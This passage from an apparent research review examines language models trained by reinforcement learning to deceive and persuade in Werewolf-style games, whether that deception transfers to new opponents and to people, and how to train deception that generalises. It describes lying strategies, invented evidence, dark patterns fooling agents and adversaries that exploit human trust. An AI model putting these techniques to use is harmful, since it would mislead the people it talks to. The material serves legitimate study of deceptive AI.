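Between imitation and update 240, falsification fell by 15.9 points, with a 95% interval of 9.3 to 22.5. Partial lies replaced it, and truthful answers did not increase. At update 180 the fall was only 6.5 points, which could be due to chance.

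The model carried its style of deception into conversations quite unlike its training games, but that style won it no extra games against Qwen3.8. This roughly fits the intermediate view, on which the model learns a general preference for claims that are hard to check but delivers them in a way that suits one audience. The two findings aren't quite comparable, though, because the AI-LieDar results measure how the model answered, not whether the simulated person believed it. Some of the shift may also be an artefact, because after reinforcement learning the model failed to respond on about 4% of its turns, and a judge could mistake silence for concealment. Su and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 85% of the time, but He and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-6-Luna, which also played the simulated person.

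### A better detector, or a flaw in Gemma?

Qwen3.8 may simply be better than Gemma at catching liars. Before training, the model won 26.7% of its games as the hidden side against Qwen3.8 and 45.8% against Gemma. When it played the majority, it did slightly better against Qwen3.8 than against Gemma, so Qwen3.8's advantage seems to lie in finding hidden players.

Models differ widely in this ability. In the Werewolf games run by He, Zhou and Sap, villagers played by GPT-5-mini cast 77% of their daytime votes for a werewolf. Those played by the small Qwen3-1.7B did so with only 16% of their votes, well below the 43% expected from random voting. In the same tournament, Gemma-3-27B ranked last of ten models at bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, although it was the strongest open-weight model overall.

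One recorded game against Gemma hints at what the trained model may have been exploiting. Playing the chameleon, the model repeated another player's clue, "wool", then copied almost word for word a speech accusing a player named Laura of being the chameleon. All five players, including Laura herself, voted for Laura. During training, the share of the hidden side's speeches that nearly copied an opponent rose from 2% to 45% at update 120, then fell to 3% at update 240. Copying the group may be a good disguise among players who can reason their way to voting for themselves, but a more attentive opponent might notice it.

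Agents can also build a good record at catching werewolves by relying on a simple cue. In *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026), GPT-4.1 played every role, and the villagers won all 11 games of an ordinary version. When a Jester, a player who wins by being voted out, replaced one villager, the villagers won only 35% of games and the Jester won 58%. Mittal argues that voting out whoever looks most suspicious is enough to win the ordinary game but fails when a player wants to look suspicious. A deceiver trained against listeners who rely on one cue could learn to control that cue and gain no advantage over listeners who rely on another.

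If Qwen3.8 were just a harder target, it should have resisted what the model learned from imitation as well as what it learned from Gemma. A formula from Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, makes this argument more exact. They studied a stripped-down game in which a villager must choose between a mafioso, who lies about being innocent, and a detective, who knows the truth. They proposed that the mafioso's chance of winning, p, follows

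ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Each model has one value of each, and the formula contains no term for particular pairings. Costa and Vicente fitted it to 14,000 games among ten models that had no special training for the game. On combinations left out of the fitting, its squared error was 76.6% lower than that of a constant prediction of 50%. Among models that have not trained against one another, general skills seem to explain most of who fools whom.

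The hidden side's results do not fit this pattern. In the formula, a rise in m raises the log odds of winning by v times that rise, so the ratio between the gains against two listeners should be the same whatever caused the improvement. Imitation raised the hidden side's log odds by about 0.24 against Gemma and 0.50 against Qwen3.8, while reinforcement learning raised them by 0.99 against Gemma and 0 against Qwen3.8. Under the formula, a single deception skill cannot produce both pairs of numbers. The six games are more complicated than Costa and Vicente's, so the formula is a rough guide here, but the results suggest that the model learned something about Gemma in particular.

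I don't think the experiment rules out a second explanation, in which the model learned a modest general skill at deception. Imitation may have removed blunders that any opponent would notice, and reinforcement learning may then have taught the model enough to fool a poor detector but not a good one. If so, the model would also fool other poor detectors, perhaps including people. Testing it on a third opponent, as easy to fool as Gemma but from a different developer, could separate the explanations. A short period of further training against Qwen3.8 would also help, since a model that lacked only the right delivery should recover quickly.

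### The villagers' audience stayed the same

The majority side succeeded against the new opponent and the deceptive side did not, but the change of opponent altered the deceptive side's task more. In Werewolf, the werewolves have to fool four villagers, and all four became Qwen3.8. When the trained model played the villagers, only the two werewolves changed, and each villager still had to persuade three copies of itself. The results therefore may not mean that honesty carries over to new opponents better than deception does.

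Much of what the villagers learned was how to work with those copies. After reinforcement learning, the Seer announced inspection results in 63% of speeches, up from 35%, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%. In 37 of 60 Werewolf games against Gemma, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games. Sometimes they coordinated by doing little more than repeating each other. In one game, the Seer named two suspects who were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted", and the other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word. The village voted out a werewolf. Unfamiliar teammates might have found this bizarre, but the copies followed it, and they would have followed it just as well against Qwen3.8.

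The villagers still had to work out whom to vote against, and in doing so they did face new opponents. He and colleagues found that the trained model also cast more of its votes for hidden players when it played against nine other models from the tournament. The skill of reading players seems to have carried over to unfamiliar ones. The experiment provides much weaker evidence on whether the model could influence them honestly, because testing that would require placing a single trained villager among teammates run by another AI.

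The same limit applies to Zhang and colleagues' results, which at first appear stronger. They trained a model to play the entire village in nine-player Werewolf. Its main reward depended on identifying hidden roles correctly and moving votes in the intended direction, not on whether the village won. The trained model then played 100 games against each of nine models playing the wolves. The village's win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B.

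Seven of the nine opponents were Qwen models, so the set was less varied than it might seem. Zhang and colleagues give no win rates for an untrained village against the same nine, so we can't tell how much of the trained village's success came from training. Training probably accounted for a good deal of it, since the village's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training. In a separate comparison with five wolf-side models, raters preferred the trained village's play in 42 of 74 matched pairs and the untrained village's in only 7.

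Zhang and colleagues trained one deceptive role in a different experiment. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to draw votes onto somebody else. Training raised the share of votes against the Minion's chosen target by 28.7 points for a DeepSeek model and by between 2.1 and 11.8 points for four others. The honest skill they trained, persuading players in the game Avalon to approve or reject a team, improved by 10.6 to 21.3 points across the same five models. Training therefore improved deceptive steering less reliably, even before any change of opponent. Zhang and colleagues did not test the trained Minions on new listeners, and they acknowledge that influence in their games may rest partly on "model-specific exploitation".

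### A persuader that asks questions

A fairer test of influence changes only the listener. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained Qwen3-4B to persuade a simulated person to do something, such as adopt a new hospital protocol. A frozen Qwen3-14B played that person, following a hidden profile that specified the reason for resisting, which could be a firm belief, a sense of threatened identity, a dislike of pressure, or conflicting motives.

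After each reply, the training program put three yes/no questions to a copy of the listener: whether the persuader had understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. For each question the program subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The average of the three results, B, runs from −1 to +1, and the persuader's reward for a turn was half the change in B:

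reward = (B after − B before) ÷ 2

In one dialogue, a lab manager wanted a senior scientist to register a study's plan in advance. After two turns of questions and reframing, B was −0.98. The persuader then proposed a 30-day trial with no forms or committees. B rose to +0.45, and the turn earned about 0.72. The persuader never saw these numbers during a conversation.

A further reward depended on the outcome: +3 for full agreement, +1 for conditional agreement, −1 for no decision and −3 for refusal, adjusted by an AI judge's opinion of the persuader's strategy. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on belief changes, which made the outcome reward count for relatively less, the persuader moved the listener's beliefs just as far but won full agreement in only 30.0% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 52.5% at the original weight. The untrained model won full agreement in 5.0%.

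Liu and colleagues then replaced the listener in 60 of those scenarios with models the persuader had never encountered. The table shows how often each persuader won full agreement.

| Persuader | Qwen3-14B, the training listener (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 52 | 75 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 38 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 23 | 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 12 | 10 |

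With one conversation per scenario, each figure has a standard error of up to 6.5 points, so the drop from 52% to 45% could be chance. The trained persuader did best with each of the three listeners, even though its rewards came from the yes/no answers of only one. Liu and colleagues did not test the untrained Qwen3-4B on the new listeners, so we don't know exactly how much of the gain carried over. The untrained model would probably have done badly too, since the larger Qwen3-14B won over the new listeners only 10 to 12% of the time.

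The trained persuader's advantage was mostly in winning full agreement. When conditional agreement is also counted, it and GPT-5.6 Luna had the same success rate with Claude Haiku 4.5, 76.7%. The listeners also had different weaknesses. In the 20 scenarios involving a perceived threat to the listener's identity, the persuader won full agreement from Qwen3-14B in 13, GPT-5.6 Luna in 16 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6.

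The persuader may have succeeded with new listeners because it found out what they wanted. About 80% of its opening turns contained an open-ended question about the listener's concerns, and it left concrete plans and requests for a decision until later. An agent that begins this way doesn't need to know a particular listener's objections in advance. A werewolf has far less opportunity to do the same, because it speaks only once a day and might look suspicious if it showed unusual interest in what would make people trust it.

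A less flattering explanation is that the three listeners were similar, because they all followed the same written procedure for reaching a decision. It told them to end a stalled conversation, refuse anything outside their values, and agree once every concern had been resolved. If the persuader learned to satisfy that procedure, changing the model behind the listener would have left the persuader facing much the same opponent. Qwen3.8 and Gemma, by contrast, shared no script beyond the rules of the games.

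### Why openness might carry over better

A better listener can help an honest speaker but hurts a deceiver. In Costa and Vicente's formula, suppose the detective is somewhat better at getting the truth across than the mafioso is at hiding it, so that m − d is −0.5. With the same two speakers, the mafioso wins 44% of games when the villager is unresponsive (v = 0.5) and 27% when the villager is responsive (v = 2). The persuader's listeners likewise had no reason to resist a proposal that met their concerns, whereas villagers who believe a werewolf's lies make their own side more likely to lose.

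The choice of reward is a weaker explanation. Zhang's and Liu's teams rewarded changes in beliefs or votes along the way, while He and colleagues rewarded little besides the final result, so any trick that beats Gemma would earn more reward. But their majority side learned from the same kind of reward and kept its gains when the opponent changed.

The persuader also may not have been honest. It did not hide what it wanted, but neither the three questions nor the judge's criteria covered whether its statements were true. In many conversations it cited figures, results or precedents that the listener usually could not check. If it invented some of that evidence, Liu and colleagues trained a persuader whose deception did work on unfamiliar listeners, and whether a strategy carried over depends less on its honesty than on whether the listener was looking for a lie.

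## Training with varied opponents and modelling their beliefs

He and colleagues used reinforcement learning against Gemma alone, and their model's gains as the hidden side did not carry over to Qwen3.8. Training against many different opponents might produce deception that works on more models, because a trick that fools only one of them would earn little reward. An agent could also learn to work out, during a conversation, how its current target reasons, and choose its words to suit. Varied opponents may encourage this too, since an agent that always faces the same opponent has little to gain from working out how that opponent reasons.

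### Why variety weakens a trick

Target A takes an accusation as a sign that the accuser is innocent, while target B takes it as a sign of guilt. Suppose each target votes against any player it thinks is more than 25% likely to be a werewolf. A werewolf can then avoid A's vote by accusing someone and avoid B's vote by staying quiet, because silence raises A's suspicion from 30% to 46% and lowers B's to 18%. The last two rows of this table are invented.

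| What the werewolf does | Escapes A | Escapes B | Average, half the games against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accuses someone | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always keeps quiet | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Makes a speech that works fairly well on both | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Watches the target first, then accuses or keeps quiet | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Training against A alone leads to constant accusation, because accusing A works 100% of the time. Against an even mix of A and B, constant accusation does much worse than giving a speech that suits both or finding out which one is listening. But if A appeared in 90% of the games, always accusing would escape 90% of the time and beat both alternatives. The share of games played against each opponent therefore matters as well as the number of opponents.

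### Growing a pool of opponents

Developers rarely know in advance which opponents would expose a trick. Lanctot and colleagues proposed an algorithm, *policy-space response oracles*, that creates such opponents as training goes on. For werewolves and villages, it would work like this:

1. Start a pool for each side with one policy that plays at random.
2. Play every werewolf policy against every village policy and record the average scores in a table.
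3. Use the table to compute a *mixture* for each side, meaning a set of weights for how often to use each policy.
4. Train a new werewolf policy against villages drawn from the village mixture, with one draw per game. Train a new village policy against the werewolf mixture in the same way.
5. Add the new policies to the pools, play the missing match-ups, and go back to step 3.

In step 4, training searches for the werewolf policy π that maximizes

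Σ σ(k) × u(π, k)

where σ(k) is the weight on village k and u is again the average score. If the villages in the pool resemble A, the new werewolf learns to accuse people. The next village then learns to distrust accusers, as B does, and joins the pool without replacing A. Later werewolves have to cope with both.

The rule for setting the weights changes what the agent learns. Putting all the weight on the opponent that is currently learning gives ordinary simultaneous training, while weighting all earlier opponents equally gives an older method, *fictitious play*. Equilibrium weights may leave out some opponents, so the agent gets no practice in situations that only those opponents create. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guaranteed every opponent in the pool a minimum share of the games.

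In their laser tag test, a faster version of the algorithm reduced the loss caused by swapping partners from 34.2% to 5.5% on the first map, and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the map with the worst loss. On the first map, the agents' score with their own partners fell only slightly, from 30.44 to 28.20, while their score with strangers rose from 20.03 to 26.63.

A pool is harder to build in a language game because nobody can list all the possible speeches. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B write several different speeches at each point in a seven-player game, and grouped similar speeches into a small set of strategies. They then used an algorithm from poker research to search for a near-equilibrium mix of these strategies, fine-tuned the model toward that mix, had it write new speeches, and repeated the process.

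In the first round, some of the werewolf's speeches accidentally gave away its role. These speeches later disappeared, and the model began to invent Seer results and to defend its partner by shifting suspicion onto others. It won more often than four earlier Werewolf agents, whichever side it played. But versions of a single model wrote all the speeches, so the pool could include only habits this model produced.

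Including even one unfamiliar player in training can rule out some tricks. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Among Us, a game in which crewmates discuss who among them is the imposter killing the others. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on saying nothing. Only the imposter spoke, so everyone voted it out. This won nearly every game at first, but would have failed against an imposter that knew the convention or with a crewmate that didn't. Sarkar and colleagues fixed the problem by freezing one crewmate so it never picked up the others' conventions.

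### Persuaders trained on several kinds of listener

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of varying how the listener reasons. They trained three small language models as prosecutors on cases from the Old Bailey. GPT-5-mini played the court, which began each case 50% sure of guilt and heard the prosecutor over three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the court's belief in guilt, so it could be at most 0.5.

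Some prosecutors faced only courts instructed to follow Bayes' rule. Others faced a mixture, in which each game's court received one of five rules: Bayes' rule, conservative updating, motivated updating, Grether's model, or a rule that gives evidence more weight when it forms a causal story. Cheng and colleagues then tested every prosecutor on 100 cases with a mixture of courts. In a separate test, they set the court's Grether parameters to values estimated from real verdicts in 446 court sessions. The table gives the average rise in belief.

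| Prosecutor | Untrained, mixed courts | Trained on Bayesian courts, mixed courts | Trained on mixed courts, mixed courts | Trained on Bayesian courts, realistic courts | Trained on mixed courts, realistic courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

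Against mixed courts, Llama and Qwen did about 12% better when trained on the mixture than when trained on Bayesian courts. Mistral's 2.5% gain is within the margin of error. Against the realistic courts, training on the mixture helped Llama and Qwen far more, while Mistral did slightly worse.

The Llama and Qwen prosecutors that trained on the mixture also did better against Bayesian courts, where specialists should have had the advantage. Llama's result rose from 0.454 to 0.491 and Qwen's from 0.431 to 0.493. The simplest explanation is that they learned a better way to present a case to all of these courts, rather than how to adapt to each one. Cheng and colleagues' examples fit this explanation, since the prosecutors learned to stress causal links, answer objections in advance and handle weak evidence more carefully.

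The courts also shared a weakness. Cheng and You (2025) explain in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that if a Bayesian listener understands how the speaker chooses its messages, its beliefs after hearing them must average out to its original belief. Such a court would end up surer of guilt in some cases and less sure in others. Llama's Bayesian courts instead ended up about 99% sure of guilt on average. Unless nearly every defendant was guilty, they were taking the prosecutor's presentation at face value, so the prosecutors got little practice against a court that allowed for their motives.

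Persuasion can carry over to new listeners even without varied training partners. Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B to argue for disputed claims against a single listener, Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how far the listener's position moved on a seven-point scale. In three-round conversations, one training method increased the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points. On Mistral-7B, which wasn't used in training, the shift rose from 1.34 to 1.67, about twice as large a gain. On Qwen2.5-7B it rose only from 0.80 to 0.86, and without margins of error, that gain could be due to chance. These listeners had less reason for suspicion than a villager has, which may be why the gains carried over.

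### Working out how a target reasons

To adapt to a target, a deceiver needs second-order beliefs about what the target has seen, how the target expects guilty and innocent people to behave, and what it currently believes about the deceiver. The deceiver also needs to know how much suspicion would trigger a vote.

The conversation provides evidence about all of this. Suppose a werewolf thinks it is equally likely to be facing A or B. Another player accuses someone, and the target says that this makes the accuser look innocent. If A would say so 80% of the time and B 20%, the werewolf should now be 80% sure that it faces A. A second, independent remark of the same kind would raise this to 94%:

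(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

The werewolf can then accuse someone with much less risk. The Bayesian belief manipulation reward used similar quantities, but it trained agents to estimate the beliefs of opponents they already practised with, while the werewolf revises its estimate using what a new target says.

An agent that knows only A and B could do this calculation with two ready-made responses, and it would have nothing suitable for anyone else. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, built an agent of this kind. They trained a separate best response to each known opponent, along with a classifier that estimated which opponent the agent was facing. The agent chose the action with the highest combined value:

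value of an action = Σ (probability of opponent k) × (value of the action against k)

In an apple-gathering game with three possible opponents, the classifier improved the agent's average score. It also made the results more variable, because the agent played badly when the classifier misidentified the opponent. Someone watching the agent play those three opponents would think it was adapting, but it could only treat a person as a blend of the three.

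### What trained models know about their listeners

Language models can learn to use evidence as it builds up in a conversation. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to identify the wolves in Werewolf and scored it from 0 to 1 on how completely and accurately it did so. Training raised its score from about 0.42 to 0.53 after the first day of discussion, and from about 0.34 to 0.75 after the third. But a werewolf already knows who the wolves are, so it needs to work out whom the villagers suspect, which this test did not measure.

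Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models playing for the village did better when told to write down their beliefs about other players' roles, to plan how to influence those players, or both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 30% when it only tracked roles, 12% when it only planned its influence, and 34% when it did both. Planning influence without tracking roles may have led it to push the group toward the wrong suspects. The other four models did slightly or clearly better with the planning instruction alone, so a model can sometimes influence other players without writing down its beliefs about their roles.

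Sarkar and colleagues rewarded messages for changing what listeners believed. Before and after each message, they asked every living crewmate whom it would vote for and added up the probabilities on the true imposter. If B is that total, a crewmate's reward for speaking was:

reward = B after − B before

The imposter received the opposite reward, so it gained by lowering the crewmates' belief in its guilt. Imposters learned to accuse other players in the style crewmates used, and crewmates sometimes believed them.

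The full method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but most of the improvement came from training them to identify the imposter. The reward for speaking added relatively little and didn't require a model of the listener. Untrained imposters already copied the crewmates' style to some extent, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest that language models can do this just by imitating whoever spoke earlier.

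Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, gave a persuader an explicit estimate of its listener's state of mind. The estimate describes the listener's beliefs, desires and intentions, along with its openness, commitment and mood. The persuader sees only what a network can infer from the conversation, while a separate, frozen network provides the estimate used for scoring. Its reward for a turn is:

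reward = (a weight × progress toward the goal) − (a weight × error in the persuader's estimate)

The simulated listener is also trained, with rewards for both resisting the persuader and behaving rationally, so it cannot do well just by refusing everything.

One task was to persuade someone to donate to charity. Against the harder of two simulated listeners, the persuader succeeded in 78.8% of 99 conversations, compared with 61.6% for a version that had not trained against an adaptive listener. Its worst result across three simulated listeners was 73.7%, versus 61.6% for the other version.

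However, both versions used scripted help with opening the conversation and asking for a commitment. Without it, the trained persuader succeeded with the harder listener 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% for a model trained only to imitate example dialogues. With 99 conversations, that difference could be chance. The comparisons remove the scripts or the self-play, but none removes only the estimate of the listener's mind, so they don't show that the estimate helped.

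*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) also provides direct evidence against a general skill at modelling minds. It reports that reinforcement learning on tasks testing theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe, did not give small language models an ability that carried over when the structure of the task changed. A model can apparently get better at answering questions about beliefs by learning how those questions are constructed. Larger models may do better.

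Researchers could also look for a representation of the target's beliefs in a model's internal activity. Finding one would show that the model has the information, but they would still need to test whether changing the representation changes what the model says.

### A test for adaptation

None of these results shows a model changing its message because of what it has learned about how a listener reasons. An experiment could test this by keeping the game the same and changing only the evidence the model gets about the listener's reasoning.

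Suppose a Werewolf game has several versions, which differ in what the last undecided voter has said just before a trained werewolf speaks to them. The roles, deaths, votes and accusations are the same in every version. In one version, the voter has said that in earlier games the wolves kept quiet and the villagers accused people. In another, the voter has said that in those games the wolves did most of the accusing. The two remarks are equally long and friendly, and neither gives any information about who is guilty in the current game.

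The voter should be a program that follows Bayes' rule with expectations the researchers have chosen, so that they know in advance which message would work better. They can then measure:

adaptation = share of speeches that accuse someone when the voter trusts accusers − share when the voter distrusts them

A positive number means that the message changes in the right direction. The change could still be a reaction to particular words, so the researchers should also run a version that assigns the same remark to a player who has since died. That player's expectations no longer affect the vote, provided the living voter's own expectations are known and stay the same. The researchers should also test voters who reason in ways that no training opponent did, for example by distrusting anyone who agrees with the majority.

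| What the agent has learned | Familiar kind of voter | New kind of voter | Remark from a dead player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One style for everyone | No change | No change | No change |
| A reaction to certain words | May change | Unreliable | Changes in the same way |
| A fixed repertoire with a classifier | Right change | Unreliable | No change |
| How to work out a voter's reasoning | Right change | Right change | No change |

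For the new kind of voter, the researchers would measure agreement with the majority instead of accusations. Each trial needs only one speech, so large samples are easy to collect. With 400 speeches per version, the difference between two versions' shares has a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers should also test the untrained model, because it may already have learned to adapt to listeners from human conversation. They should also check that the changed speech lowers the voter's suspicion, since an agent can recognize what a voter expects and still say something unconvincing.

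### How varied is a pool of language models?

A pool of ten language models may vary much less than its size suggests, because the models learned from similar text. Telling them to reason differently doesn't necessarily solve this. In Cheng and colleagues' study, courts told to use motivated updating should have been hard to persuade. With the settings used, the updating formula limits the rise in belief to 0.25, or to about 0.44 if each round starts from the belief the previous round produced. But the Llama prosecutor trained on mixed courts raised belief in these courts by 0.446 on average, and the Mistral one by 0.482. Probably GPT-5-mini, which played the courts, didn't follow the formula closely, and the courts were therefore more alike than their instructions.

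A better measure of variety is whether the opponents have to be deceived in different ways. Researchers could train a deceiver against each model in the pool and test it against all the others. If a deceiver trained against one model does equally well against another, the second model adds little variety, even if a different company made it. By this measure, Cheng and You's Llama and Mistral listeners look fairly similar as targets for persuasion. Gemma and Qwen3.8 look quite different as targets for a hidden player, so language models aren't all interchangeable as opponents, even though they all learned from human text.

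Some similarities among the models in the pool could help a deceiver learn to fool people. If every model treats evasiveness as a sign of guilt because human writing describes guilty people that way, many people probably do too, so a deceiver that learns to avoid seeming evasive would have learned something useful outside the pool. A shared tendency to believe any confident statistic is riskier to rely on, because training would reward the deceiver for inventing statistics and no opponent in the pool would penalize it.

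Developers can add opponents that don't share a language model's habits, such as programs whose expectations the developers choose, or models trained to resist the current deceiver. The programs vary only in ways their designers think of, and in Go, repeated training against attackers still left KataGo vulnerable to new versions of the same attack. Human opponents could respond in ways that neither method would produce, but reinforcement learning needs thousands of games, which is why developers use AI opponents.

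## How well AI stand-ins predict what deceives people

A *stand-in* is an AI that takes a person's place in training or testing. An exploit learned against a stand-in will still work on people who share its flaws, so it matters how closely stand-ins resemble people in what deceives them.

An AI stand-in can resemble people in how often it is fooled, or in which messages fool it most often. The percentages below are invented examples of how often each message fools its target.

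| Message | AI stand-in | People with the same weaknesses | People with different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a statistic | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Appeals to loyalty | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Admits a small fault | 50% | 10% | 40% |

A deceiver trained against this stand-in learns to cite statistics, which is the best choice against the first group of people and the worst against the second. So a stand-in much more gullible than people can still lead a deceiver to the right message, but a safety test using it would overstate how often that message works on people.

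Training also favours messages that suit the stand-in's quirks. Suppose the persuasiveness of messages follows a bell curve for both the stand-in and people, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. A message two standard deviations above average for the stand-in will, on average, be only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average for people. The drop could be larger in practice, because training can produce messages quite unlike those researchers used to measure the correlation.

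### The same deceptive designs, shown to people and AIs

Many websites use deceptive designs, often called *dark patterns*, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra. AI agents can now operate a web browser, so researchers can show people and AIs the same pages.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added nine kinds of deceptive design to 55 live consumer websites and gave shopping tasks to 29 people and five AI agents. Of the 29 people, 25 believed that the designs were part of the original websites. People avoided 67.5% of the designs, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. Mostly the same designs worked on both groups. People avoided hidden information only 18% of the time and the agents 8 to 15%, while both avoided fake reviews and other false signs of popularity more than 90% of the time.

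This is the best evidence that AIs resemble people as targets. It is less precise for any single kind of design, where the percentages have standard errors of up to 9 points. People avoided preselected options 44% of the time, while one agent avoided them only 13% of the time. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and any agent on any single kind of design, but they could have missed fairly large differences.

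Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, used 600 generated tasks and 100 saved from real websites, and got a very different result. The table shows how often the deceptive designs worked in each study.

| Designs | People (%) | AI agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, all designs | 33 | 32–38 |
| Guo and colleagues, false signs of popularity | 9 | 6–7 |
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated tasks | 31 | 60–79 |
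| Cuvin and colleagues, real websites | 33 | 55–71 |
| Cuvin and colleagues, false signs of popularity | 18 | 60–94 |

People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies. The share that agents fell for roughly doubled from the first study to the second, even when the underlying model was the same. GPT-5's rate, for example, rose from 32% to 71%. So a claim that AIs are about as gullible as people means little without details of the tricks and the software connecting the model to the page.

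That software has flaws of its own. Guo and colleagues found that giving some agents the page's code along with a screenshot helped them find close buttons that were hard to see. But the same software sometimes drew a box around a disguised advertisement and left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. Learning to exploit those boxes would not teach a deceiver anything about how to deceive people.

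The way Cuvin and colleagues generated their designs may also have favoured tricks that work on AIs, because an AI agent attempted each task and its results could guide changes to the design. They ran this process only once, to avoid fitting the designs to that agent. The gap between people and AIs was still wide on real websites, so such fitting can't be the main explanation for it. Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible, so a more capable AI isn't necessarily a better stand-in.

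Both studies mostly tested AIs on tricks that people had designed for other people, whereas the dispute is about tricks that AIs learn against other AIs and then try on people. A training program could find tricks that no human designer would think of, as one did in Go, and the overlap between AIs and people on familiar tricks is weak evidence of how people would respond to those.

### What people and models notice in a werewolf's speech

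A closer comparison comes from Werewolf itself. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected speeches from 150 Chinese-language games played by 12 language models. Three people who knew the game rated 392 of the speeches without knowing who had made them, scoring traits such as how much the speaker over-explained in its own defence and how hard it tried to seem trustworthy. A language model had scored nearly all the same speeches, and its scores correlated with the people's average ratings at 0.67 to 0.92 on the five traits compared.

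The language model matched people's ratings of emotion much more closely than a simple program that counted emotional words. The program's counts had a correlation of only 0.16 with those ratings, and nearly all the difference in counts between wolves and villagers came from one Chinese word meaning "too", as in "too much of a coincidence".

People rated the wolves higher than the villagers on four of the traits, so the speeches contained cues that people could notice. Five language models, shown a few labelled examples, told wolves from villagers 61 to 70% of the time from a single speech, where random guessing would give 50%. Cui and colleagues did not compare this with people's accuracy. Their results suggest that people and language models notice similar things, but don't show that they reach the same verdict. Targets A and B heard the same accusation, and only one became more suspicious.

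### Simulated people are often too agreeable

Developers often tell a language model to play a person, and Liu, Shen and colleagues trained their persuader against such a stand-in. Most of the evidence on how well these stand-ins work comes from agents that help users, a setting without deception.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language models playing users in the same tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users than with real people. The simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several earlier studies which found that models playing users tend to be predictable and cooperative, and to write in a tidier style than people do.

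A persuader that trains only on such listeners gets little practice with people who are impatient, vague or annoyed. Language models can be too trusting in other ways, as when they played Liar's Poker as though nobody bluffed. These findings suggest that a persuader will usually have more success against a simulated person than against a real one. They don't show whether the messages that work best on the simulation also work best on people, which matters more for what a deceiver learns.

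### Fitting a stand-in to human choices

Researchers can also build a stand-in from records of what people did. The clearest test of this method is an old one with very small networks, by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They went through the same steps for each of three tasks:

1. Record people doing an ordinary version of the task, and fit a network to predict each person's next choice.
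2. Use reinforcement learning to train an adversary against that network.
3. Try the adversary on new people.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and sometimes received a reward. The adversary decided in advance which square would give a reward on each turn, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It tried to make people prefer one of them, the target square. It rewarded the target square early on, and later placed the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it. The 157 new participants chose the target square 70% of the time.

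The adversary controlled which rewards these people saw, which led them to act as though the target square gave better rewards, even though nobody told them anything false. A seller who discloses selectively similarly controls which evidence a buyer sees.

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary's ordering caused more errors without deceiving people, since the errors didn't depend on any false belief.

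The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could give some of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, also succeeded, so the method can be used for purposes other than exploitation.

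Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the first task with a simple learning program in place of people, then tested each adversary on the other's target. Since the squares offered equal rewards, an adversary with no influence should get about 50%. The last column takes 50% as the untrained result and gives the share of the gain over it that remained after the swap.

| Adversary trained to influence | Tested on | Choices of target square | Share of gain kept |
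|---|---|---|---|
| The program | The program | 73.4% | |
| The program | The network fitted to people | 58.1% | 35% |
| People | The network fitted to people | 76.4% | |
| People | New participants | 70% | 76% |
| People | The program | 55.2% | 20% |

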